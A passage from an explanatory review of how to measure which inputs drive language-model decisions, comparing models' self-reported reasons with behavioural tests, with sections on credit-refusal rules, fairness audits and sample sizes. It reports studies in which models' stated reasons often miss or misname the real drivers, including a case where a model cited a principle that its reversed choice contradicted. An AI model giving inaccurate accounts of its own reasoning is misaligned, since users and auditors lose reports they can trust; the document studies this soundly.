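When the researchers replaced a risky passage with another from the same category, the rating changed in 31–33% of trials, whether the model had named that category first, second or third. The category stayed the same, so these changes must come from the wording, the severity of the passage or chance. A necessity score for "profanity" can therefore depend partly on which profanity the prompt contained.

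GPT-5.4 allows a comparison of reasoning effort within one model:

| Reasoning effort | Stronger feature unnamed, adviser | Stronger feature unnamed, prompt risk | Correlation with necessity, adviser | Correlation with sufficiency, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

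This table measures omissions by sufficiency, and they fell steadily with more reasoning. The model may have named better features, or reasoning may have changed how it picks an adviser from an almost blank profile, which is what the sufficiency score measures. The correlations improved from no reasoning to low effort, but not consistently after that. With three features and at most 100 responses, each average correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the differences between low, medium and high effort may be due to chance.

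All the clients and prompts were synthetic. Real client profiles would have more typical combinations of age, income and wealth, and the decisions and self-reports might differ. The researchers cannot release the exact records because some of the material is proprietary or harmful.

### A formula fitted to many choices

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared language models' stated reasons with behavioural weights. In each problem, a model chose between two options and named the single most important attribute. Both options were rated low, medium or high on the same four attributes, and each was better than the other on at least one. Two drugs, for example, might differ in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other problems concerned public policies and software. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B,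 each with and without extended reasoning.

For each model and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices in 400 training problems:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f,

where d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f, from −2 to 2. The product β_f × d_f is the attribute's contribution. The fitted driver of a choice is the attribute that contributes most towards the option that the formula predicts. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, their contributions are 1.5 and 2. Safety is then the driver of this choice, although efficacy has the higher weight in general.

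On 100 new problems per subject, the formula matched 80.4% of the models' choices. A formula that gave every attribute equal weight matched 69.2%, so the fitted weights captured real preferences. The attribute a model named matched the fitted driver in 61.0% of cases. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy with extended reasoning.

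The match rate of 61.0% could hardly have gone much above 80%, because when the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver is an advantage of the option the model rejected, which the model is unlikely to give as its reason. But some matches are also easy to get. If the researchers drew the three levels evenly, each option beats the other on exactly one attribute in 24% of problems. In those problems, a model that names any advantage of its chosen option will name the driver whenever the formula predicts the choice correctly. Over all the problems, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver about half the time, which is not far below the models' 61.0%.

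Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed similar amounts to the decision. Freedman and Toni measured the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the option the model chose. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps. If safety and efficacy contribute almost equally, naming either one is reasonable.

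When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, the models named it in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random. In a separate conversation, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was without choosing an option, and the top-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases. Models were thus no more accurate when they gave a reason along with a choice than when they assessed the attributes separately. One possible explanation is that both answers came from the same general views about what matters.

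### The 314 disagreements

When the stated attribute and the fitted driver differ, either could be the one that mattered more. Freedman and Toni examined 314 such cases from three combinations of model and subject. In each case they changed the two attributes separately and recorded whether the model switched to the other option:

| Change | Choices that switched: fitted driver | Choices that switched: stated attribute |
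|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 186 (59.2%) | 113 (36.0%) |
| Set it to medium for both options | 187 (59.6%) | 96 (30.6%) |

This result favours the fitted driver because the altered problems provided new evidence. The researchers had fitted the formula to choices between complete profiles, so removing its driver was not guaranteed to have the larger effect. If the stated attributes had been right and the formula wrong, removing the stated attributes should have had the larger effect.

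However, this does not establish what caused each choice. Removing the fitted driver left about 40% of the choices unchanged, perhaps because another attribute was enough to support the same option. Removing the stated attribute changed more than a third of them, so in some cases both attributes probably mattered.

Some choices would have switched even if the attributes had not changed. When the researchers repeated a problem, sometimes with the options or attributes in a different order, two runs gave the same choice only 73.3% of the time on average. This chance variation should affect both columns about equally, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it inflates both percentages.

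The fitted driver also depends on the formula. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible formulas that predicted choices about equally well. On the three main subjects, one gave a different driver from the original formula in 4% of cases and the other in 7%. Freedman and Toni describe the driver as a reconstruction from behaviour, not as ground truth.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a similar gap in medical decisions. Models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From these choices and the models' own estimates of the probability of illness, the researchers calculated how much weight each model gave to a missed illness relative to a false alarm. All the models they evaluated struggled to report this relative weight accurately when asked directly. The weights apply to outcomes, not to input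 features such as age. The calculation also depends on each model stating a probability close to the one it acts on, although the results changed little when the researchers elicited the probabilities in other ways.

### Altered records and altered weights

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B scored how much each field had contributed to their decisions. The researchers then deleted the fields in order of importance and measured how quickly performance fell. They reported the area under the performance curve, which is lower when the scores identify the important fields better.

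Across ten datasets, the self-reports averaged between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the model and the prompt. Two methods that calculate importance by altering records and observing the decisions averaged between 0.03 and 0.09, but they have an advantage because they use the same kind of evidence as the test. The self-reports were also unstable across prompts. Kendall's τ between one model's rankings under two different prompts averaged between 0.29 and 0.66.

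The self-reports were still useful for narrowing the search. Teofili and colleagues asked for scores with three prompts, kept the fields that most often ranked near the top, and altered only those. This hybrid method was nearly as accurate as testing every field and cut the cost by up to a factor of ten. It works if the important fields are on the shortlist, even when the self-reports rank them in the wrong order.

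In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) altered the models' self-reports. Four models classified texts such as film reviews, listed the factors behind each answer and gave each factor a weight. The researchers changed the weights slightly, returned them to the model and asked for a new probability. A linear formula based on the weights explained between 16% and 42% of the variance in the new probabilities, depending on the model and the texts. So the models adjusted their answers to the weights they received, but this does not show that the original weights had produced the original answers.

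Chen and colleagues also rewrote the texts to reflect the altered weights. They then put the weights that the model reported for each rewritten text into the formula, which predicted the model's new probabilities with fairly small errors. This still tests whether a model's reports are consistent with its answers. They state that they did not set out to establish whether the factors were causally correct.

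### Do explanations help to predict decisions?

Someone who reads a model's explanation may mainly want to know what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict this. The observer sees one case and the model's decision on it, then predicts the model's decision on a slightly different case, once without the model's explanation of the first decision and once with it.

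Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An NSG of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They gained 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%.

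The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and five language models acted as the observers. For most datasets, the second case in each pair was another real row that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real rows avoids impossible combinations of feature values and tests changes to more than one feature at a time.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with an NSG ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger Qwen 3 models generally gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among commercial models. The explanations from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved little or not at all with more reasoning. The explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than their longer reasoning, perhaps because the relevant factors were easier to find in 135 words than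 in 722.

The average NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. For a few models, explanations of such dilemmas made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for one Gemma 3 model.

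The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little strong, because some observers may have made the same mistake without the explanation.

Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When the model's decision stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. Observers that were more accurate without explanations gained less from them. Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. An even more accurate observer might gain still less.

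### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one with no connection to how the model decided. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Models making the decisions | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
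| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The Gemma 3 models also have this advantage but do no hidden reasoning, so the advantage is not just due to reasoning that only the model can read.

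Another model's explanation provided 88–95% of the benefit of the model's own explanation, so most of what helps the observer is general knowledge that capable models share. The rest is specific to the model but need not come from examining its own decision process. For example, a belief that high blood sugar is especially dangerous will tend to appear in a model's explanation and also affect its decision in the next case.

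The study also examined whether misleading explanations occur mainly when the most influential features change. Overall, the connection was weak, so a feature's influence does not reliably predict how well a model will explain its use of that feature. In the breast cancer data, the degree of malignancy influenced the models' answers most, but changing it did not make highly misleading explanations more common. The most influential features were harder for the models to explain in the data on income and on employees leaving their jobs, while the diabetes data showed almost no relationship.

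### How an inaccurate ranking can help

The models in Pawar and colleagues' adviser task omitted a stronger feature more than half the time, while every model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave useful explanations. These findings are compatible because an explanation is useful if it improves on what the observer would have guessed without it. Suppose six of a client's 18 features have about the same influence on a recommendation. A model that names three of them in an arbitrary order will have a ranking correlation near zero, and may well omit a feature that scores slightly higher. The observer still learns that these three features matter more than most of the others.

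Written explanations also contain information that a list of feature names leaves out. For example, "The tumour is small, so recurrence is unlikely" names the feature and gives the direction of its effect. An observer can use that direction to help predict the model's decision for a patient with a larger tumour, regardless of where tumour size ranks in importance.

An explanation can improve predictions even when it names the wrong feature. In the lender example, the model approves homeowners, but its explanation lists income as the most important feature. Suppose an observer sees one decision and must predict the decision on another, randomly chosen applicant. Without an explanation, the observer might guess that the second decision will match the first, which is right 50% of the time. An observer who believes the explanation will predict approval only for applicants with high incomes and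 will be right 90% of the time, because income and home ownership point to the same decision for 90% of applicants. The NSG is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, although income never affects a decision on a complete form.

The same explanation is a poor guide to decisions when only one entry changes. If the lender switches the answer about home ownership on every form, income and home ownership match for only 10% of the applicants, so the observer is right only 10% of the time. Switching income instead gives the same result.

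*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduces this problem by using pairs of cases that differ in at most two features. But two related features, such as income and home ownership, can still change together. Testing pairs that differ only in income separately from pairs that differ only in home ownership would show whether an explanation identified the feature the model uses or one that usually accompanies it.

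## Choosing a measure and reading a disagreement

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's decisions even when it names the wrong feature, so the right measure of importance depends on its purpose. For the lender, different purposes have different answers:

| Purpose | Measure to use | Answer for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what affects repayment | An experiment, or associations combined with causal assumptions | Income |
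| Choose which variables to collect | LAO score for the present model, conditional association for a new one | Keep income, drop home ownership |
| Predict the model's decisions on changed inputs | Share of decisions that change, or behavioural weights | Home ownership |
| Audit the use of a protected attribute | Share of decisions that change with the attribute and with its possible proxies | Home ownership, which differs between groups |
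| Tell an applicant why the lender refused | Sensitivity of that applicant's own decision | Home ownership |

Self-reports are not the best measure for any of these purposes, but they are easy to collect, so they are useful for choosing which features to test first, as Teofili and colleagues did with product records.

Sensitivity scores can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world, even when the model predicts well. Biologists train models on experiments that suppress one gene at a time and record how the activity of other genes changes. Raskutti and colleagues point out that any interference with a cell can change gene activity. A model may therefore have learned only the general effect of disturbing a cell, and nothing specific to the suppressed gene. Even if suppressing one gene does change another's activity, the effect may pass through other genes, which matters to a drug developer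 looking for a direct target.

A test meant to predict a model's decisions should change the inputs in the way the user expects them to change. If applicants might correct a single answer on the form, the test should change one entry at a time. If a lender is preparing for a recession, its test should lower income and remove home ownership together, in realistic combinations.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

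In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* quotes the requirement that the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or a failing score.

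The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must not leave out a principal one. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

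This duty was still in force in late 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about these notices, one on complex algorithms, that the agency withdrew in May 2025, but the regulation itself stayed in place. In April 2026 the agency amended other parts of Regulation B, those on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. The amendments took effect on July 21, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit challenging the amendments, filed on October 29, but the duty to give reasons is not in dispute.

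Under this standard, the lender could not rely on its model's self-report, which would give income as the main reason for refusing a low-income renter even though the model did not use income. Ranking variables by their association with labels would lead to the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues found that self-reports also often leave out a stronger feature.

A measure of behavioural sensitivity could satisfy the duty if it applies to the individual applicant and compares that applicant with suitable others. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average of people who only just passed and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 5 for time in the job, while people who just passed averaged 30 and 25. The applicant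 fell short by 10 points on income and 20 on time in the job, so time in the job is the first reason.

When the total score is a sum of points, each shortfall equals the size of the feature's interventional Shapley value, with people who just passed as the background cases. Shapley values can therefore extend the method to models without separate points for each feature. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it does not mention Shapley values, so a lender using them would have to show that the results are similar.

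Other versions of the Shapley value would not work for the lender. For a refused low-income renter, the conditional version would list income as a reason, although the model did not score it, and the version that leaves absent entries blank would list no reason.

Changing one entry at a time can also miss variables that matter. Suppose a model approves only people with both a high salary and large savings. If an applicant has neither, improving just one does not change the refusal, so both have a necessity score of 0. The lender has to improve them together to discover that both are reasons for the refusal.

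A feature's name may also be too vague. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage because it could not establish that an applicant's income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, because the current income was sufficient. A sensitivity test that treated income as one feature could not distinguish the amount of income from its expected duration, so the bank would need to vary them separately.

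### Auditing a protected attribute

If the protected attribute is an input, an auditor can change it on every form and count how many decisions change. If it is not, the auditor needs to know both which features are associated with the group and whether the model's decisions depend on them. In the lender example, income and home ownership both differ between groups, but only home ownership affects decisions on complete forms.

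The amended Regulation B treats neutral criteria as discriminatory only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging a group, as quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Tests of the model can show that home ownership works as a proxy, but evidence of intention would have to come from other sources, such as records of why the lender chose that feature.

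Audits that compare approval rates also need enough people in each group. Ferrara criticises audits that compare a single figure with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, under which a group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. If the true rate were 50% for everyone, and the auditor already knew the larger group's rate precisely, a group of 20 applicants would fail the rule by chance about 13% of the time, and a group of 200 about 0.2% of the time. Ferrara recommends using statistical tests suited to the size of the group and reporting the smallest disparity detectable in the data. If that disparity is large, finding no difference is not evidence of fairness.

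Changing the attribute on existing forms partly avoids this problem, because the auditor can test every form, however few members of the group applied.

Ferrara also proposes comparing explanations instead of decisions. The auditor trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's Shapley values. If it does better than chance, the explanations differ between groups. This test can detect two biases that cancel out in the approval rates. For the lender, the second model would be right 58% of the time, because 58% of group A own homes and 58% of group B do not. But it would be right 60% of the time if the lender's model approved people by income alone. A positive result is therefore a reason to check which features differ, but it does not by itself show that the differences are unjustified.

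### Eight patterns of agreement and disagreement

The table below gives the most likely interpretations of each combination of high and low scores. Association means marginal association with the label, and sensitivity means the share of decisions that change when a different valid value replaces the original. "High" means clearly higher than the score of a feature known to be irrelevant.

| Association | Report | Sensitivity | Likeliest readings | Test to separate them |
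|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The report reflects the model's rule, or general knowledge happens to match the rule | Change the rule and ask again in a fresh conversation |
| High | High | Low | The report comes from general knowledge, or another feature backs this one up | Change both features together, and each alone |
| High | Low | High | The report misses a real influence, or the question asked for too few features | Ask for a score for every feature |
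| High | Low | Low | Another feature carries the same information, or the model neglects useful information | Check whether the best achievable accuracy falls without the feature |
| Low | High | High | The model relies on an uninformative feature, or the feature is informative only in combination with others | Measure its conditional association |
| Low | High | Low | The report repeats a common belief, or the feature matters only in rare cases | Test the rare cases separately |
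| Low | Low | High | The model has an unreported reliance on an uninformative feature, or unrealistic replacement values caused the changes | Repeat the test with realistic values |
| Low | Low | Low | The feature is irrelevant, or it affects decisions only together with another | Change it together with other features |

In the lender example, applicants' income is strongly associated with the labels and ranks high in the model's self-report, but changing it alone has little effect on decisions. Both readings of that pattern are partly right. Switching income and home ownership together reverses the decision for a high-income homeowner, but so does switching home ownership alone. Income therefore doesn't affect decisions when the form is complete, and its high rank in the self-report probably comes from general knowledge. The model uses income in place of home ownership only when the home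 ownership entry is missing.

A lender may have labels only for the applicants it approved, so anyone interpreting a low association should first check that the feature varies among the labelled cases.

For an auditor, the most worrying pattern is a feature with high behavioural sensitivity but low association with the labels and low self-reported importance. Neither studying the data nor asking the model would reveal that the feature affects decisions.

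### A procedure for comparing the measures

1. Fix the question. State the purpose, the cases of interest and whether the question is about single decisions or an average. A ranking for one applicant and a ranking for the whole table can both be correct and still differ.
2. Ask about the model's own decisions. For example, "Which entries on this form, if different, would have changed your decision?" is better than "Which features predict repayment?" Provide a fixed list of names and ask for a score for each, so that the model cannot omit any.
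3. Change the inputs in at least two ways, such as replacing an entry with another valid value and erasing it. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend stating what counts as an absent feature, what the comparison case is and how the method alters inputs.
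4. Group correlated features. Test each one alone and then the group, because a group score can hide which member the model uses.
5. Include an irrelevant control feature with random values, such as the weekday on which someone printed the form. Freedman and Toni used a similar control. If changing the weekday alters 8% of decisions, a score of 8% for another feature is no evidence that its content matters.
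6. Repeat unchanged inputs to measure noise. If 5% of decisions differ between identical runs, random variation accounts for most of the control's 8%, and the rest may come from sensitivity to any change in the text.
7. Compare only features present in all the rankings, and rank them again within that shared list. Report the omitted features separately, since leaving out an influential feature is itself an error.
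8. Report uncertainty. Draw new samples of cases from the original set, with replacement, and recalculate every ranking. If two features often change places, report them as tied.

With ten features, one control, 100 cases, two kinds of change and three unchanged runs, this takes 100 × (11 × 2 + 3) = 2,500 calls to the model, plus the self-reports.

AlMarri and colleagues also suggest varying the order and format of the features, since language models can be sensitive to both, and randomising the features or labels to see whether the explanations break down as they should. A researcher who replaces feature names with neutral codes has to measure sensitivity again, because a language model also uses the names to make its decisions, so the original scores may no longer apply.

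AlMarri and colleagues also recommend correcting agreement for chance. When there are three possible answers and guessing is right a third of the time, the corrected score is

(agreement − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

An agreement of 50%, Gemma-2-9B's result without explanations, becomes only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How many cases a ranking needs

If p is the share of decisions that change and n is the number of cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is

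1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a change rate of 50% (1.96 × 0.05) and about 6 points for a rate of 10%.

Comparing two features is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose ten features have true change rates of 32%, 35%, 38% and so on up to 59%, and the errors for different features are independent. With 100 cases, the margin for the difference between two rates is almost 14 points. Only features at least five places apart differ by more than that:

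| Cases | Margin for one rate near 50% | Margin for a difference | Pairs whose true difference exceeds the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points | 15 of 45 |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points | 28 of 45 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points | 36 of 45 |
| 2,500 | ±2 points | ±3 points | 45 of 45 |

Even these counts are optimistic, since a study will miss a difference just above the margin almost half the time. Testing every feature on the same cases can help if the features tend to change the same decisions, because some of the error then cancels. But ten features make 45 pairs to compare, and even if all ten had the same true rate, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level.

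This noise also limits how well a self-report can score. With 100 cases and these ten features, a report with the features in the correct order would correlate with the measured ranking at only about 0.85 on average. With ten features, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so a fairly good report could fail the test.

Rankings by lost accuracy are often worse. Suppose there are 100 cases, and deleting any of the ten features changes 10 answers between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely. The average effect of each feature on accuracy is then zero, but each measured effect has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The highest of the ten will typically be around +5 points and the lowest around −5, so one feature will look valuable and another harmful purely by chance. Reducing the margin of error for each feature to one point would take about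 3,800 cases.

With only 100 cases, a researcher can still separate features that change most decisions from features that change almost none. Sorting the features into two or three broad groups, and marking the uncertain ones, would represent that evidence better than ranking them from first to tenth.
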